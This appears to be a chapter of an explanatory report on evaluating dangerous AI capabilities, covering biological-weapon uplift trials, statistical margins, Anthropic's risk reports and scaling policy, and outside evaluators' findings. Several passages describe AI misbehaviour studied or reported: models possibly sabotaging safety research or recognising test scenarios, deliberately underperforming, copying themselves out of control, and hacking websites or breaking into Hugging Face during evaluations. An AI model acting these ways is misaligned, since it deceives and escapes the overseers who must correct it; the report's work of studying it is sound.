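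The guidelines recommend a stricter limit on false positives for new causal claims, 0.5% instead of the usual 5%. This makes sense for a claim that AI improves teaching, but in safety work, such as a trial of weapons uplift, it makes a real danger easier to miss unless the trial is much larger. Reporting estimates with intervals, which the guidelines prefer to a yes-or-no verdict on significance, avoids much of this problem.

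Few companies had run such trials by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one for Anthropic and none for the six other AI companies it assessed.

### Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4

That trial appears in the system card that Anthropic published in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The comparison group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

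The comparison group scored 25% ± 13% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11%, and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%. Anthropic reported uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Its threat analysis had indicated that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 times or more would create significant additional risk.

At face value, Opus 4 was below the acceptable limit. But the groups were tiny, so the true ratio could be quite different from 2.53. Anthropic doesn't explain the ± in its description of the trial. Suppose it marks a 95% confidence interval. A candidate ratio r then fits the data if the gap between the Opus 4 score and r times the comparison score is no bigger than chance would usually produce:

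|63 − 25r| ≤ 13 × √(1 + r²)

For r = 2.8, the gap is 7 points and the right-hand side is 39, so 2.8 fits easily. Ratios from 1.6 to 5.4 fit. If the ± is instead the standard deviation of individual scores in groups of nine, the averages are more precise and the range is narrower.

| Model | Reported ratio | Range if ± is a 95% interval | Range if ± is a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.53 | 1.6 to 5.4 | 1.8 to 4.1 |
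| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70 | 1.0 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.7 |

On both readings, the range excludes a ratio of 1, so Opus 4 helped people write better plans. Both readings also allow that the uplift was acceptable or that it was in the undefined zone between 2.8 and 5. The first reading just allows a third possibility, that the uplift created significant additional risk. Anthropic concluded that the result was "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3", its name for the next level of safeguards.

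Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not meet the bar for the stronger safeguards. The trial supports that conclusion if the ± is a standard deviation, but not if it is a 95% interval, because the range then includes 2.8. Anthropic had other evidence, including Deloitte's finding that Sonnet 4 performed clearly below Opus 4. But the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one.

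The upper benchmark may also have been impossible to meet. With the comparison group at 25%, even a perfect score for the Opus 4 group would have been only a fourfold uplift, below the benchmark of 5. Anthropic gave "raw uplift" of at least 0.8 as an alternative. If that means the difference between the groups, it was impossible too, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. A developer can avoid this by working out, before the trial, which comparison scores would make each verdict possible.

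Some of the evidence pointed towards lower risk. Every participant hit critical failures, and Anthropic considers written plans much weaker proxies for real attacks, which also require materials, persistence and practical skill.

### Why Anthropic acted on an unresolved result

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) includes filters that monitor what users ask and what the model answers, along with stronger security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required these safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

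The policy also required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless the company could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic could not show that with a range that included both 1.6 and 4.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced the safeguards while the company was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed them. The company might return to the weaker safeguards if it found they were enough. It explained that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. Opus 4 had also done clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related proxy tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested.

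The trial was only part of the reason. After releasing the previous model, Anthropic had already decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced one, even if it hadn't yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready early and to learn from using them. The filters existed by the time the trial results arrived, and Anthropic expected them to raise computing costs only moderately and to block some legitimate requests. Since unnecessary safeguards would do fairly little harm, a committee weighing that mistake against leaving out necessary ones could justify the safeguards even at a low probability of danger.

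Precaution was less useful for persuading anyone else. In the February 2026 post introducing its rewritten policy, Anthropic acknowledged that its internal uncertainty was a weak argument for industry-wide action. A rival could reasonably reply that Anthropic itself hadn't concluded that the threshold was crossed.

### From written plans to a real laboratory

Someone can write a good plan without the skill to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run by the nonprofit Active Site, that tested practical skill directly. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory, without human guidance, in 39 four-hour sessions.

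An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and, without safety filters, the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The tasks used harmless materials to represent steps in building a virus, and staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks.

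Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The P value was 0.759, so if the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time.

Most experts had expected a different result. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came out for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of trial participants would succeed without models and 27% with them. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 8% and 16%.

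### "No significant difference" and "no effect"

If the true completion rate without AI models is 6.6%, the trial's interval allows a rate with models anywhere from about 2% to about 17%. The trial therefore doesn't show that models are no help in the laboratory.

The trial was too small because completions were much rarer than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and 150 people would have been enough to detect a gap that wide. With only nine completions in total, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate itself, the researchers would have needed about 500 people.

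Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped a little. On the first of the three core tasks, 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers turned to this pooled analysis only after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so the pooled estimate deserves less weight. The trial is weak evidence that the models provide a modest benefit, though it is better evidence that the benefit isn't very large.

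### The margin an equivalence test would have needed

Researchers who want to show that an effect is negligible need an equivalence test. They choose a margin beforehand and start from the assumption that the model makes a difference at least that large, rather than no difference, as in an ordinary test. They can reject that assumption only if the confidence interval for the effect stays inside the margin.

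Strict equivalence requires ruling out large effects in both directions. For safety, only an increase matters, so the upper end of the interval just has to be below the margin, as in the FDA's rule for diabetes drugs. The wet-lab trial had no such margin, but its results show how large one would have had to be for the trial to pass.

| Claim | Part of the interval that matters | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|
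| Models changed completion little in either direction | Both ends, 0.24 and 2.62 | More than 4.2-fold |
| Models didn't raise completion much, with a 2.5% chance of error | Upper end of the 95% interval | More than 2.62-fold |
| Models didn't raise completion much, with a 5% chance of error | Upper end of the 90% interval | More than about 2.2-fold |

The trial therefore couldn't rule out a doubling. It would have narrowly met a margin of 2.8, Anthropic's figure for acceptable uplift. If one more person with a model had finished, the upper end of the 95% interval would have been about 3.1. Choosing 2.8 after seeing the result would also defeat the purpose of setting a margin in advance.

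If the models truly made no difference and 6.6% of people in both groups completed the tasks, the researchers would have needed about 920 people for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling with a 95% interval. With a completion rate of 30%, they would have needed only about 150, the number they had. Using a pilot study to set the right task difficulty can therefore reduce the number of participants needed far more than clever statistics can. But easier tasks may be worse stand-ins for making a weapon.

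The survey by Parry and colleagues suggests a way to justify the margin. They asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without. This raised the median estimate from 0.3% to 0.7% for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. A regulator could decide how large a rise in risk would justify safeguards, then work back to the uplift that would cause it. The relationship between uplift and risk is uncertain, though, because the middle half of the original risk estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

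### Help on a screen and help at the bench

Also in February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported on novices who worked on eight sets of biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the most involved. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, entirely above the interval from the laboratory study.

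The two trials' results are compatible, because one trial measured correct answers and the other measured physical work. If a threshold refers only to "significant uplift for novices", a developer could reach opposite conclusions depending on which trial it ran. The threshold has to specify which outcome to measure as well as the size of the effect.

Zhang also found that models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices weren't getting the best available help. The same may have happened in the laboratory, where 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image to them. As METR points out, an uplift trial measures the model's ability and the user's skill together, so it can understate what attackers will manage after months of practice. Simply using the models more didn't seem to help, since participants who did so were no more likely to succeed at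 the first core task.

The harmless stand-ins create errors in both directions. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and tested each task separately, which spared participants some of the hardest parts of a real project. But a real attacker wouldn't have to stop after eight weeks or avoid asking other people for help. Nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real-world effect.

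### Results that arrive after the models have changed

Four new frontier models came out during the wet-lab trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. By then, developers needed to know about newer models than the ones tested.

A later analysis of the transcripts, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, suggests how much that matters. It looked at a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original coding credited 56 people in the AI group with getting it right, but their notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable approach in their final attempt. Twelve people went on to complete that task, so the success rate among those with a workable approach could have been as high as 41%, instead of the 21% that the original coding implied.

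Bad advice may therefore have caused more of the failures, and lack of manual skill fewer, than the headline result suggested. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. Future trials could find more uplift, and the 2025 interval does not rule that out for a 2026 model.

METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quick tests that companies run on every model in between. The wet-lab trial cost $1.9 million, less than one leading biology benchmark, and adding another model to a trial costs relatively little. Finding people to run the trial was harder than paying for it, since it took a team of four more than a year. The proposal also assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, which it can't do if it has published the model's weights.

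### Trials published later in 2026

Anthropic included two more uplift trials in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In the trial on virology protocols, average scores ranged from 0.27 for the comparison group to 0.68 for people using the new model as an agent, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a digest of the card. The ratio of 2.5 is almost the same as for Opus 4 a year earlier, but the tasks were different, so this doesn't show that progress had stopped. The ratio also could not have exceeded 3.7 with a comparison score of 0.27. The number of critical failures distinguished the models better, averaging 4.3 for people using Mythos Preview and 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6.

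Amazon published a much larger trial in July. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. One group worked without the model, another worked with it, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

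Amazon defined "material uplift" in advance as an improvement on at least one measure that was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons and covered at least 10% of the scale. Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological domain met this definition. Amazon added safeguards before wider release, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold when retested.

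The trial also shows that the quality of a model's written instruction is a poor guide to uplift. Experts rated the instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of chemical cases and 68% of radiological ones, but only the radiological domain had material uplift.

With a minimum effect, a trivial improvement can't trigger an alarm just because the trial is large. But the rule requires proof of danger, so the three negative verdicts are less reassuring than they look. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 20% of the scale and Amazon corrects for 20 comparisons. With 45 people using the model and 92 without it, a difference in new plans has to reach about 11% of the scale to be significant. A true improvement of exactly 10% on one measure would then reach significance only about four times in ten. To rule out material uplift in the other three domains, Gupta and colleagues would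 have to show that the upper ends of the intervals were below 10%.

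## Write an open-ended account of the risk

Amazon concluded that its model gave no material uplift in three of the four domains. Those verdicts alone don't show whether the model was useless in a domain or fell just short of the company's threshold. A risk characterization can make that difference clear if it includes the right information.

### What to include

The account should start with a threat scenario that describes who causes the harm, how, and at which point the model helps. Without one, readers can't judge which results matter. The table shows what the developer in the running example might write. The score of 3 out of 40 and its interval come from the original test, and the rest is illustrative.

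| Part | What the developer might write |
|---|---|
| Threat scenario | A small criminal group uses the model to find an unknown flaw in a hospital's software and shuts down the network |
| Evidence that the model could help | It solves 9 of 40 tasks if it gets ten attempts at each |
| Evidence that it couldn't | All nine tasks have the same simple type of flaw, and the model made no progress on an emulated hospital network |
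| Test conditions | Main score of 3 out of 40 with one attempt per task, one hour, a basic debugger and safeguards off |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval of 2.6% to 19.9% for the main score; the tests would probably miss about one capable model in four |
| Safeguards | With safeguards on, the model solves 1 of 40; outside testers got past them after 30 hours of work |
| Overall judgement | Low, meaning between 1 chance in 1,000 and 1 in 100 per year that the model contributes to such an attack |
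| What would change it | A debugger that doubles the main score, any success on the emulated network, or a quicker way past the safeguards |

The judgement needs numbers because one reader may take "low" to mean a one-in-ten chance and another a one-in-ten-thousand chance. The last row lets readers check later whether the judgement still holds. If a better debugger comes out in March and doubles the score, the developer has already agreed to review the judgement.

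The table gives scores with and without safeguards, as *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends. The score with safeguards is more relevant to ordinary customers. The score without them matters if someone steals the model's weights, or if the company discovers that it never switched the safeguards on for some users.

### Two ways to report on Claude Mythos Preview

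The AI Security Institute tested whether models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, would sabotage safety research. The results show how much a pass can leave out. The table compares the institute's findings with the entries a pass-fail table might contain.

| Question | Pass-fail entry | What the institute reported |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model try to sabotage the research unprompted? | No (pass) | No attempts in these scenarios |
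| Was it willing to do the research? | None | It refused substantially less often than earlier models |
| Could it tell the scenarios from real use? | None | Yes, reliably, when prompted to; this may have affected its behaviour |
| Would it ever undermine such research in practice? | No, by implication | The evidence is insufficient to conclude that it never would |

The clean record is more reassuring because the model was willing to work, though its ability to recognise the scenarios weakens that reassurance. A release committee that saw only the pass would probably trust the model more than the AI Security Institute did. The institute considers the science too young for outside evaluations to certify that a system is safe, and treats them as a snapshot of the system's capabilities and weaknesses.

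In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic assessed whether the model might act autonomously in ways that later contributed to serious harm. It examined six pathways, including the model deliberately underperforming on safety research and copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic judged the risk very low but higher than for earlier models, and described observations that could change that assessment. A verdict of "acceptable" alone would have been the same for Mythos Preview and its predecessors, so readers wouldn't have learned that the risk had risen.

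Open-ended testing can also reveal weaknesses that a score doesn't show. When METR tested the later Mythos 5, the model sometimes misinterpreted nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. On a looser research task, it chose poor measures of success to focus on. These observations help a reader judge whether the model could run a research project alone, even though METR's tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its ability.

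### How Anthropic's thresholds became ambiguous

Anthropic's safety framework has moved from thresholds towards accounts of this kind. Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, Anthropic had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, if a model exceeded a stated capability level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a public promise not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless Anthropic had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

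Measurement problems appeared within a year. In October 2024, Anthropic listed ways it had fallen short of its own policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. The policy also called for a safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale, but the company's methods couldn't predict that far ahead with confidence.

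In 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The next hard case was an AI research threshold, which covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main misalignment risks and explained how it had reduced them.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it had already promised to report on sabotage risk for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. On 10 February it also published the report for Opus 4.6, which gives a graded account of the risk rather than a yes-or-no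 answer.

Version 3.0 of the policy followed two weeks later. Anthropic said that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", because models had approached thresholds and the company couldn't tell whether they had passed them. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but this mostly hadn't happened. And it doubted that it could deliver the safeguards for higher levels on its own. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

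The new version separated what Anthropic planned to do whatever its competitors did from what it recommended to the whole industry. Many of the most demanding safeguards became recommendations. The new version also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public but non-binding goals, and Risk Reports, which assess the company's models every three to six months.

### Why a company might not declare a crossing

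According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued that the old policy had given it a bad incentive. Crossing a higher threshold could require very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company stood to gain by not declaring that it had crossed one.

Suppose that declaring a model above a threshold would delay its release by six months, at a cost of $1 billion, and that the evidence is evenly balanced. If the company calls the model "below", it saves the $1 billion unless someone later proves that it should have known better. If the chance of that is 5%, the penalty would have to exceed $20 billion ($1 billion / 0.05) before declaring the model "above" became cheaper. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The company can save the money without lying, by resolving each doubtful point in its own favour.

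Version 3.0 reduces this incentive by making it less disruptive for a model to cross a threshold. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that every developer have security strong enough to resist well-resourced state-backed attackers, and controls that even the developer's chief executive couldn't get around. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, assess its models' alignment and publish the results. Anthropic can declare that a model has crossed this threshold without having to stop work.

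The drawback is that crossing the threshold now guarantees less protection. Lighter duties make a company that judges its own model more willing to declare a crossing honestly, but they also make that declaration less useful. Having someone else judge the model would ease this problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes governance by third parties as probably the best way to implement its industry recommendations.

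### What the current policy requires

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It keeps thresholds for four threats:

- helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new ones
- misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems
- automated research

A Risk Report has to describe each threat, the evidence about the models' capabilities and behaviour, and the safeguards and how well they work. Anthropic must then assess the remaining risk, discuss whether a model has crossed a threshold, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. The report must also cover notable departures from the safeguards Anthropic described last time. It doesn't have to state uncertainty or what would change the verdict, although Anthropic has included such material.

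The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. If the decision relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, must also approve the report.

### How the August report arrived at "low"

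Anthropic's latest Risk Report is 186 pages long and covers models up to 15 July 2026. One is an internal system known only as "Model 2", which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an explanatory post on the forum LessWrong. The company raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low".

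Anthropic built this part of the report around eight claims. It divided the risk into three kinds of misalignment: kinds it already knows about, unknown kinds that appear across many situations ("pervasive"), and unknown kinds that appear only under particular conditions ("context-dependent"). The risk from each is a product of three factors:

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

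Anthropic considered unknown, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and judged that its safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a resulting catastrophe. It was less confident about context-dependent misalignment. Much of the argument depends on the first claim, that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. If that claim is wrong, misalignment is more likely to have escaped notice and harder to stop.

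Anthropic expressed most of these judgements in words, but an example with invented numbers shows why the first claim matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance of pervasive misalignment, and safeguards would fail to prevent 30% of the harm, for a product of 0.3%. If the models are better at hiding than Anthropic thinks, the figures might be 5% and 90%, for a product of 4.5%, which is 15 times as much. If there is a 10% chance that the company is wrong about this, the average is 0.72% (0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 4.5%), more than twice the original figure.

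Uncertainty can raise a risk rating even when the best guess stays the same. Anthropic, for example, wrote that its claims implied a "very low" risk but that it had settled on "low" because of increased uncertainty. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

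Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees with the rating but disputes several of the steps behind it. One of the eight claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low", so the total couldn't have been "very low". Mowshowitz also doubts that monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. Models in one evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites three times, and Anthropic noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted a review. He adds that the report concentrates on intentional harm, although a model could do great damage while pursuing some other goal.

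The argument also relies on Anthropic not having seen its models misbehave covertly, but the missed internet access suggests a detection rate well below 100%. One limitation Anthropic listed is that its models may hide things better than it believes.

In the report, Anthropic also retroactively revised for the worse the verdict on biological and chemical weapons that it had published in February, because that verdict had relied on safeguards that some of its traffic didn't have. Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. None of the ratings that changed rose above "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report.

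### Agreeing with a verdict and rejecting the argument

When a company publishes its reasoning, outsiders can check it. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used the models. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and their framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

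METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the verdict if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. If Anthropic had published only "below the threshold", METR could have accepted or rejected the verdict but couldn't have shown that the evidence for it was poor.

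METR could review the August report only on terms that Anthropic accepted. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither and prompted only minor changes, but readers have to consider that a harsher review might never have been published.

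The public and private versions of the August report differed in emphasis when describing automated research. The threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

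"Not yet" summarized the central estimate fairly, but "about two, and possibly more" would have given readers much more information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

The difference mattered in practice because the policy requires outside review only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the company has significantly redacted the public report. The Trust can also request a review but hadn't done so, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic still gained a little from being just below the threshold, but it gave METR extensive access to its data anyway. In November, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat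 en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

### Does anyone have to act on a bad report?

Version 2.2 implied that Anthropic would stop if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Under the current policy, a finding of high risk can require more analysis and more signatures, but it doesn't by itself stop a release. The policy commits Anthropic to delay in one case, when it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate research and it also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Anthropic is unlikely to have such evidence in a close race.

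Williams and Freund worry that this makes a dangerous model more likely to be released. A pause would draw public attention and might lead others to act, whereas a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release would have less effect. Other companies may also cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own commitments, without publishing comparable reports. Anthropic also still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

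Williams and Freund nevertheless became more positive as they studied the change. Anthropic's old commitment was always conditional, because an escape clause let the company lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. They had also doubted that Anthropic would pause. Keeping the promise to pause and then using the clause would have tempted the company to play down how much risk its models added. Williams and Freund prefer an open admission that Anthropic won't pause alone, especially since it kept its safeguards and now reports on internal models too. They still think it could have promised more without giving up much, such as board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

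Anthropic's main defence is that a developer pausing alone lets the least careful companies set the pace and loses its ability to do useful safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledges that the version's biggest change was moving away from the implied commitment to pause. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and version 3.4 adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

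*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give something up without a rule that forces it to. But a binding commitment matters most when managers don't want to pause, and this case doesn't show what they would do then.

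The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that the frameworks of five leading companies "have weak teeth", and urges Anthropic to reverse part of version 3.0. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a forum post, argues that current testing puts the burden of proof on the public, because companies can carry on until someone shows that a particular system is dangerous. That objection applies strongly to a graded report that nobody is required to act on, because development continues if nobody does.

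### What happens to outsiders' findings

Companies can also leave outsiders' findings unanswered. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Harvard study from November 2026, examined 449 reports on AI evaluations by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers extracted 1,120 distinct findings. They classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' predefined criteria for significant risk.

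They then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each of the 179, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and credited the finding. They found no such response for 154 (86%). They also found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had influenced policy, but only one case involved binding action.

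The 86% probably overstates how often companies did nothing, because a company that fixed a problem without announcing it counts as not having responded. The public can't tell which problems were fixed this way and which were ignored. But even if companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, 77 significant findings (43%) would still have gone unanswered.

The study doesn't show whether companies respond more often when a finding crosses a threshold. Anthropic's precautionary safeguards for Opus 4 and Amazon's for radiological risk suggest they might, although both companies acted on their own tests and under their own rules.

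The researchers recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, modelled on oversight in industries such as food, drugs and transport. A simple version would require a company to respond to every significant finding within a set period, explaining what it had changed or why it had changed nothing. Companies would then have to respond to graded evidence even before anyone agreed on a capability threshold.

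### Standards for what to disclose

Outsiders can't assess a result properly unless the company explains how it ran the test. STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, drew on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It calls for developers to explain how a test relates to a threat, how they built and graded it, how they elicited the model's ability, how the model and a comparison group performed, and how the results affected the conclusion. For the forty-task test, the company would publish a sample program, the one-hour limit and a human expert's score.

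Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they chose because these were among the most detailed available. Each report contained useful information that the others lacked, and all three had gaps. The reports commonly omitted example test questions and full lists of elicitation conditions. The companies could therefore improve their reports a good deal just by copying one another.

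Developers have good reason to omit some details, since a published question about weapons could help an attacker or end up in a model's training data. They can give such details to a trusted reviewer instead. STREAM's focus on benchmarks is a bigger limitation, because the important evidence increasingly comes from trials with people. A complete account of a benchmark also doesn't guarantee a sound conclusion. A benchmark checklist wouldn't have caught the issues METR raised about the February report, which concerned a staff survey and the reasoning based on it.

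Reports on agents need more detail than reports on chatbots. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations simply prompted a model as a user would. An agent's score also depends on its tools, its time limit and the software that runs it, so a report that omits those conditions may leave out the main reason for doubting the result.

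## Decide when the evidence neither shows nor excludes the capability

A developer can describe every condition of a test and still not know whether its model is above or below the threshold. This is true of the model tested on forty tasks, because its interval contains the 15% threshold. The release committee still has to make a decision, since holding the model back until the evidence improves is also a decision.

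### Four ways to act on an unresolved result

The committee can test more, restrict the release, treat the model as above the threshold, or release it with monitoring and a review date. It can also combine these.

More testing makes sense when more trials could show or exclude the capability. About 150 tasks would probably be enough if the model's true success rate is 7.5%, but if it is 14%, the developer should choose another option. The committee also has to set an end date for the testing and decide how to treat the model until then. Otherwise the developer could use an unclassified model in-house for months while the tests continue.

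Restricting the release limits how many people could misuse the model, and a company can widen access later much more easily than it can take access away. OpenAI does this with a program called Daybreak, which has two tiers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*. Daybreak Blue gives a wider group of organizations general models for defensive work such as responding to an attack, and Daybreak Red gives access to specialized models for finding flaws. But restricting customers' access doesn't protect against a model that misbehaves inside the company.

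A precautionary classification, like Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4, is easiest to justify when the safeguards already exist. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. Two months later, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model classified at that level.

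Releasing with monitoring works only if the developer would notice harm early and could reverse the release, so it isn't an option when the weights are published. The review needs a firm trigger as well as a date. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that METR doesn't present as ideal, suggests that developers run light tests at every doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and before giving the model new tools. It also suggests that they fully reassess their most capable model on the market at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

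Monitoring also produces inconclusive results. Under a rule that OpenAI described in August 2026, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that a top-priority alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue it.

But a company also has to choose which models to monitor, and it may base that choice on the same judgement that the monitoring should back up. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company wasn't running this monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (The Next Web, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

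### How "cannot rule out" became Critical

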